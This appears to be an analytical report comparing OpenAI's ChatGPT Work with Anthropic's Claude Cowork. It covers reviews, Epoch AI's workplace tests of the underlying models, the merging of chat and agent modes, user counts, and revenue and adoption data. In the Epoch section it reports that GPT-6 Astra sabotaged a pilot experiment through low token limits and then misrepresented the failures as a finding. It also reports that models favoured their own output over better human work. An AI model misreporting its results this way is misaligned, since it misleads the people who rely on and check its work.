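Zhou concluded that OpenAI had caught up with Anthropic. ChatGPT Work was slower and used more tokens, but it generally delivered more complete results. Zhou recommended it for turning research into a finished product, and Cowork for organising material already on the user's computer. ChatGPT Work used up its allowance quickly, which was a serious drawback, although the comparison set a $20 plan against a $100 one.

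Three tasks show very little about which product is better. ChatGPT won two and the third had no winner. If the products were equally good and chance decided the first two tasks, one product or the other would win both half the time. Zhou also knew which agent had produced each result, and preferences about layout and tone are partly personal.

More importantly, all three tasks relied on public information from the web, so they did not test whether the agents could find the right spreadsheet in a crowded folder or work with a company's email. Zhou's advice to use Cowork for local files is therefore based on general experience and other users' opinions. The factual errors are the more useful result, because each agent produced a polished plan that would have caused a visitor real trouble.

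### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, ran a more demanding test of the models behind the two products. It collected tasks that its own staff do regularly, including designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to its employees. The October edition gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

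People graded the work by hand against a rubric, a list of requirements for a good result. A model's score is the percentage of requirements its work met. Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warned against reading 65% as two thirds of the way to automation, because some requirements are much easier than others and a model may meet the easy ones first. For instance, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

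When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then wrongly presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, and a reader who saw only that conclusion could easily believe it.

Claude Fable 5.1 failed more visibly. Epoch gave it many examples of the group's graphic style, but it made a chart cluttered with too much information. An Epoch designer's version was clean and simple. But Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it.

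In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with an average of 65%. Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong reported that GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

Fable 5.2 therefore missed about 18% of the requirements, while GPT-6.2 Astra missed 35%. An employee would still have to check both models' work, but would probably have less to fix in Fable's. The gap is notable because the two models score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. OpenAI's lead on its preferred tests of professional work did not extend to these tasks.

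The November models shared some weaknesses. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas, stop after a first attempt and have trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be cautious about having the agent review its own report instead of asking a colleague.

Epoch tested the models rather than the products built around them, so the 17-point lead for Anthropic's model does not measure the difference between Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Work. Epoch's tasks also come from one research organisation, so they may not represent sales or accounting. Still, they are much closer to ordinary professional work than most benchmarks are, and they give better evidence that Anthropic had the stronger model in November than Silicon Star's three tasks do.

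### Whether ChatGPT Work was original

Reviewers disagreed about how much OpenAI had added to Anthropic's idea. The technology analyst Benedict Evans thought ChatGPT Work did much the same thing as Cowork, inside a confusing app. Shlok, in a guest post for the newsletter Latent Space, called ChatGPT Work an "impressive, ambitious, yet underrated launch".

Shlok also found the product line confusing, especially the differences between the desktop, web and phone versions. But he judged ChatGPT Work as the result of OpenAI's own history. It brought together years of scattered products, and he thought it was close to what OpenAI would build if it started ChatGPT again with today's agents.

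Evans makes a good case about the basic idea. Anthropic was first to turn a coding agent into a general office product, and OpenAI followed six months later with the same kind of product for the same tasks. OpenAI also adopted MCP and skills from Anthropic.

OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already worked on a hosted computer in July 2025, a year before Cowork ran in the cloud. ChatGPT Work appeared two days after Cowork reached the web, too soon to have been built in response. Both companies had evidently been developing an agent that could use a person's own files and keep working without their computer.

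Having to choose a mode matters more to office workers than which company had the idea first. ChatGPT users have to decide whether a request belongs in Chat or Work, and sometimes whether Work should run locally or in the cloud. Cowork users faced a similar choice. Both companies decided to remove the need to choose between chat and the agent.

### Merging chat and agent

Anthropic moved first, and on 16 September began making all of Cowork's features available from any Claude conversation. A user can ask a quick question or hand over a larger task, such as a spreadsheet, without choosing a mode. Existing chats, tasks, projects and connectors carry over. Anthropic planned to release the change gradually to Pro and Max subscribers on the web, desktop and phones.

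Vaughan-Nichols welcomed the change as overdue, because most people do not want to decide whether a request is chat or agent work. But he cautioned that simplifying the screen does not simplify the system behind it. When Claude chooses its own tools, the user needs to know what it is doing, which data it can reach and when it has made a bad assumption.

Opening a separate Work tab reminds a manager that the agent may change files or contact other people. Merging chat and Work removes that useful reminder. In a single conversation, a question about last month's sales can turn into an edit of the sales spreadsheet after one more sentence, so clear approval requests become more important when the two are merged.

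OpenAI announced its own merger of Chat and Work on 2 November. Mangalam (2026), in *OpenAI is merging Chat and Work into one ChatGPT experience*, reported that selected users would get it first and that Codex would remain separate in the desktop app. The Spanish-language site Hipertextual headlined its article *ChatGPT copia a Claude con un cambio clave*, "ChatGPT copies Claude with one key change" (Erard, 2026). Anthropic had released its version earlier, but OpenAI had already confirmed its plan in the summer.

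OpenAI had begun merging Chat and Work by the end of November. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI wrote that the company had started with a small group of Pro subscribers (Sunil, 2026, *ChatGPT users may hit limits sooner as OpenAI merges Chat and Work*). On 29 November, the Hindi-language news site Jagran (2026) still described the merger as a test with selected Pro users, so most people still had separate Chat and Work tabs at the start of December.

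The merger also gives Chat and Work one shared usage allowance, whereas Chat previously had its own limits. ifeng's *OpenAI计划合并ChatGPT聊天与工作模式，Codex仍保持独立* (2026) reported that Plus, Pro and Business plans would combine ChatGPT and Codex usage from December and measure it in tokens.

Conversations with Instant, ChatGPT's quick-answer model, do not count towards the allowance, and people can keep using it after they reach their limit. An OpenAI spokesperson said most users should not notice a difference, but a small fraction of the heaviest users might run out sooner. One critic on X complained that OpenAI was "killing" the feature that kept a subscription worthwhile. The complaint makes sense for someone who has long discussions with a more powerful model in Chat, because those now draw on the same allowance as agent work.

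People who want only a chatbot will also lose the older desktop app, ChatGPT Classic, which OpenAI plans to retire on 30 January 2027, according to Webrazzi's *OpenAI, ChatGPT'nin Chat ve Work sekmelerini birleştiriyor* (2026). Zhou had already noticed resentment among these users in July, when OpenAI renamed the old app and gave chat a small part of the new one.

Both companies have also developed agents that act without a new request each time. On 21 October, about three weeks after OpenAI introduced Dots, Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet to Pro and Max subscribers. Duet is a separate app in which Claude works as a proactive agent. By December, OpenAI had moved Dots well beyond the preview stage.

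## Who uses it, and what it has done for the two companies

OpenAI reports a combined number of users for ChatGPT Work and Codex, which passed 35 million a week in late September 2026. This number doesn't show how many people use ChatGPT Work itself. OpenAI's revenue has also grown quickly since the launch, but the company sells several products in one subscription, so it is hard to tell how much of the growth came from ChatGPT Work.

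### Counting the users

The table lists the counts in order. The June figure comes from OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). Most of the July figures come from The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) and 凤凰网's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026). The September figure comes from 新浪网's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

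| Date in 2026 | Users | Who the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | over 5 million | Weekly users of Codex, about 20% of them knowledge workers |
| 9 July | over 5 million | Weekly users of Codex, over 1 million of them using it outside software development |
| 12 July | 6 million | Codex users, according to The Next Web; users of both products, according to 凤凰网 |
| 16 July | 9 million | "Active" users of both products |
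| 21 July | 10 million | Weekly users of both products |
| 29 September | over 35 million | Weekly users of both products |

If OpenAI counts each person once, a weekly total of 35 million could mean that 30 million people used Codex and 8 million used ChatGPT Work, with 3 million using both. The figures for Codex and ChatGPT Work could also be the other way around.

Codex was also growing fast before ChatGPT Work existed. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, an OpenAI study by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), found that its active users increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the 5 million users Codex had at the end of May would have become nearly 15 million by the end of September. The actual total was more than twice that, so growth sped up, and ChatGPT Work is one possible cause. But the GPT-5.6 models came out on the same day, and in July OpenAI gave users extra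 allowance each time the count passed another million, which encouraged people to run both agents more.

凤凰网 pointed out in mid-July that OpenAI had not defined an "active" user or separated long-standing Codex users from ChatGPT users who had just tried an agent for the first time. A weekly count includes people who ran one task and gave up.

The September total was about 3% of the 1.2 billion people who used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI also said that 2.5 million businesses used its products. In November 2025, OpenAI's *1 million business customers* (2025) had reported more than 1 million business customers, counting organisations that actively pay for ChatGPT or for direct access to its models. Many of those organisations may never have opened ChatGPT Work. According to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, OpenAI said in early December that more than 100 million people were paying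 for ChatGPT, but that figure covers every use of the product.

### What OpenAI's study measured

Johnston and colleagues analysed records of Codex use up to June, comparing personal accounts, company accounts and OpenAI's own staff. They found that 26.6% of users had used skills, and that more than 10% ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Since the start of the year, the share of individual users who requested at least one task estimated to take an experienced person more than eight hours had risen nearly tenfold.

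The study shows that people were delegating more, but not how much they gained from it. In June, for example, the median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as many output tokens as in November. A lawyer who asks for ten drafts of a contract and uses one will generate far more tokens than a lawyer who asks for one draft, without completing more legal work.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, stressed that every figure in the study came from OpenAI. Two of the study's university authors, David Holtz and Prasanna Tambe, worked on it as paid OpenAI contractors. OpenAI is best placed to count its own users, so the source is no reason to dismiss the figures, but the company also has an interest in how people read them.

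### The savings that customers report

Zapier, which sells software that automates work between apps, used ChatGPT Work to review thousands of sales leads a month. Angela Ferrante, its head of enterprise marketing, said in OpenAI's launch post that the agent traced customers' contacts through sales records, email and other tools, and found where follow-ups had broken down. It then produced a weekly dashboard for executives that showed "seven figures in potential sales".

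Those were potential sales, and the post does not report how many Zapier completed. If they were worth $1 million and a tenth of that turned into orders, the gain would be $100,000. A person reviewing the same records might also have found many of the missed leads, since part of the benefit came simply from checking the records.

Virgin Atlantic used the agent to compare its customer experience with its competitors'. Nathan Bolt, the airline's head of digital products, said on OpenAI's product page that staff gave the agent a set of customer journeys, and it went through the competitors' versions and built a dataset of where the airline was ahead or behind. He said the analysis now takes hours instead of weeks.

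OpenAI's own examples are similar. In addition to the faster month-end accounts, its sales team used the agent to turn notes from a customer conversation into a tailored proof of concept within 24 hours, which normally takes weeks. A solutions architect and a technical team also worked on it, so the result was not due to the agent alone. OpenAI's accountants already had a workspace agent for month-end close in April, and the launch post doesn't make clear whether the work took "days" before or after they had that agent.

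As evidence, these accounts have the same weaknesses. OpenAI chose them for its own marketing, which would not include a company whose trial failed. They mostly describe how long a job took from start to finish, not how many hours people worked on it. They also lack a comparison group, such as a similar team doing the same job without the agent.

A task can take much longer to finish than the hours people spend working on it. Suppose a competitor analysis takes three weeks because two people fit a total of 30 hours of work around other duties. If the agent finishes it in four hours and someone spends 12 hours checking and correcting the result, the company gets its analysis weeks earlier and saves 18 hours of labour. The earlier delivery is useful, but only the saved labour reduces the cost of the work.

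A company could run a fairer test by choosing at random which of its teams prepare next month's report with the agent, while the others work as before. It would then count every team's hours, including time spent checking, and the errors found later.

### Selling the agent to small businesses

OpenAI announced a programme for small businesses on 21 July, the same day as the 10 million user figure. Hall (2026) described it as part of a wider push to promote ChatGPT Work in *OpenAI launches small business program*. A small firm is a natural customer for an office agent because the owner often does the accounts, marketing and sales.

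OpenAI's *Introducing the ChatGPT for small business program* (2026) lists online training, in-person classes across the US, and guides that an owner can upload to ChatGPT Work to start a task. The program also offers plugins, skills and discounts from companies such as Shopify, Intuit and Dropbox. In one suggested use, the owner collects customer reviews from several branches, and the agent turns them into a training presentation for staff.

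At least some of the training was more basic. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI adds hands-on AI support for small businesses*, a workshop in Monterey County, California, on 23 July was advertised as teaching owners when to use Search, Data Analysis, Voice Mode and Projects. These are general ChatGPT features, so although the workshop could have helped to sell subscriptions, attendance would be weak evidence of demand for the agent.

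To promote the programme, OpenAI said that 78% of participants at its events the year before had built a working AI workflow in a day, and that 42% saved more than five hours a week. Those events took place before ChatGPT Work existed. Owners there worked directly with OpenAI's technical experts and volunteers (OpenAI, 2025), which ordinary subscribers do not get to do.

By December, OpenAI's small-business page was opening with a newer product, Dots, and presenting it and Codex as the agents built into the Business plan. The page quotes a demolition contractor who hopes for growth within a year, saying his dot gives him "a real shot at tripling my business."

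OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that sales to small businesses grew more in the third quarter than in the previous six quarters combined, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*. The growth coincided with the programme, but also with the new models and lower prices that every customer got that summer.

### Revenue since the launch

OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. It rose to about $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Quarterly growth therefore rose from 18% to nearly 50% in the third quarter, which began eight days before ChatGPT Work launched.

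Businesses accounted for roughly three quarters of the increase. Friar said that business revenue had doubled since the previous quarter and now made up half the total, while consumer sales had grown 20%. Business revenue therefore rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion, and consumer revenue from about $4.2 billion to $5 billion.

Friar credited the company's coding and cybersecurity products, and said OpenAI was starting to bring assistants such as Dots into companies. Dots came out on 29 September, the day before the quarter ended, so they can have contributed almost nothing to the quarter's results. Her quoted remarks did not mention ChatGPT Work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributed OpenAI's recovery to competitive models, aggressive price cuts and a greater focus on agents.

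The quarterly total cannot separate these causes, because the new models and the price cuts arrived in the same quarter as ChatGPT Work. A Plus subscriber also pays the same whether they use Chat, Codex or ChatGPT Work. Similarly, if a company buys 100 seats, OpenAI receives one payment, even if half the staff write code and the other half make slides.

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the same quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its November securities filing. That twelvefold increase cannot be attributed to Cowork either, because Anthropic also sells Claude Code, ordinary Claude subscriptions and access to its models, and it began to merge Cowork into the main product in September. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) put Anthropic's growth from the previous quarter at about 47%, close to OpenAI's.

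The two totals are not directly comparable. Anthropic counts all sales made through cloud companies as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share in some of these channels, as 金融界 explained. If a customer paid a cloud company $100 for a model and the cloud company kept $20, Anthropic would record $100, while OpenAI would record $80 in those channels. Anthropic's lead is therefore probably smaller than $7 billion, but the published totals don't show how much smaller.

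Higher sales have not made OpenAI profitable. Its adjusted operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, but fell from 150% of revenue to 109%. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) relayed the Wall Street Journal's judgement that the company "remains far off from profitability". Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million, according to Fortune.

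In November, OpenAI was seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion in its stock-market debut, The Straits Times reported. Those targets were about 47% and 45% above the companies' valuations at the time of the July launch.

### The contest for business customers

Ramp, which provides company cards and bill payment, publishes a monthly index of how many American businesses pay each AI company. Anthropic first passed OpenAI in April, three months before ChatGPT Work came out, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). The table shows the percentage of businesses that paid each company, starting just before the launch. The September figures are calculated from the changes Ramp reported for October.

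| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 42.4 | 39.5 | 2.9 |
| July | nearly 44 | nearly 40 | about 4 |
| August | 43.8 | 39.8 | 4.0 |
| September | 43.7 | 40.6 | 3.1 |
| October | 44.8 | 40.6 | 4.2 |

Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* provides the June figures, and Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) provides the October ones. Over those four months, OpenAI gained 1.1 percentage points and Anthropic gained 2.4. By this measure, the launch did not help OpenAI catch up.

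*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that Ramp has a large sample of more than 85,000 businesses and records payments instead of asking people what they use. But the sample leans towards technology companies and leaves out large enterprises that manage their spending elsewhere. It also misses free accounts, so it doesn't count people who use ChatGPT Work on OpenAI's free plan.

The index also counts a business that pays $20 the same as one that pays $1 million, and many businesses pay both companies. In October, 56.8% of the sample paid for some AI product, so at least 28.6% (44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8) paid both OpenAI and Anthropic. That is at least 70% of OpenAI's customers in the sample. If one of these businesses moved most of its budget from Claude to ChatGPT, neither company's share would change.

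Measures of spending were better for OpenAI. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, reported that businesses' spending on tokens grew 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic in October. In early September, spending on OpenAI's models had also passed spending on Anthropic's for the first time since February 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Marshall (2026) cautioned in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* that large companies often buy models through private contracts or cloud providers, and OpenRouter's data doesn't include those purchases.

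Programmers probably contributed more to this shift than office staff did. When OpenAI began to grow faster than Anthropic in the summer, Kharazian attributed it to developers increasingly choosing GPT-5.6 Sol and to disappointing use of Anthropic's Fable 5, according to InternetUA. He did not credit ChatGPT Work in the comments it quoted.

Marshall also reported an August survey of 169 people at organisations with at least 100 employees. Of the 75 organisations that used OpenAI's tools for building agents, 52 made them their main platform, compared with 17 of the 45 that used Anthropic's. The survey covered developer tools such as OpenAI's Agents SDK, not ChatGPT Work, and its respondents were self-selected. The leading platform changed from Microsoft in the spring to Anthropic in June, back to Microsoft in July and then to OpenAI in August.

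Ramp's new figures on spending by department are the best indication of the size of the market for office agents at the time. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Customer service accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June, possibly because of customer service chatbots. All other departments, including finance, sales and marketing, made up the remaining 14.7%.

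If OpenAI's $5 billion of business revenue was split the same way, those other departments would have spent about $0.7 billion across all of OpenAI's products in the third quarter. This estimate is rough because Ramp's customers are American and the split covers every AI supplier. It also leaves out people who pay for Plus or Pro themselves and use the agent at work. Even so, office work outside engineering and customer service was a small part of what companies spent on AI.

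Spending was also uneven between companies. The top 1% of businesses in the sample spent a median of $10,200 per employee per month. Kharazian estimated that 1% of businesses provided 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue from the group. The median business spent $16.32 per employee, less than the price of one Plus subscription.

OpenAI and Anthropic also face growing competition for these customers from SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. In October, 6.3% of businesses using Ramp paid SpaceXAI, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. Kharazian compared SpaceXAI's Grok Bots agent to Claude Cowork and expected the company to put more pressure on both rivals' prices.
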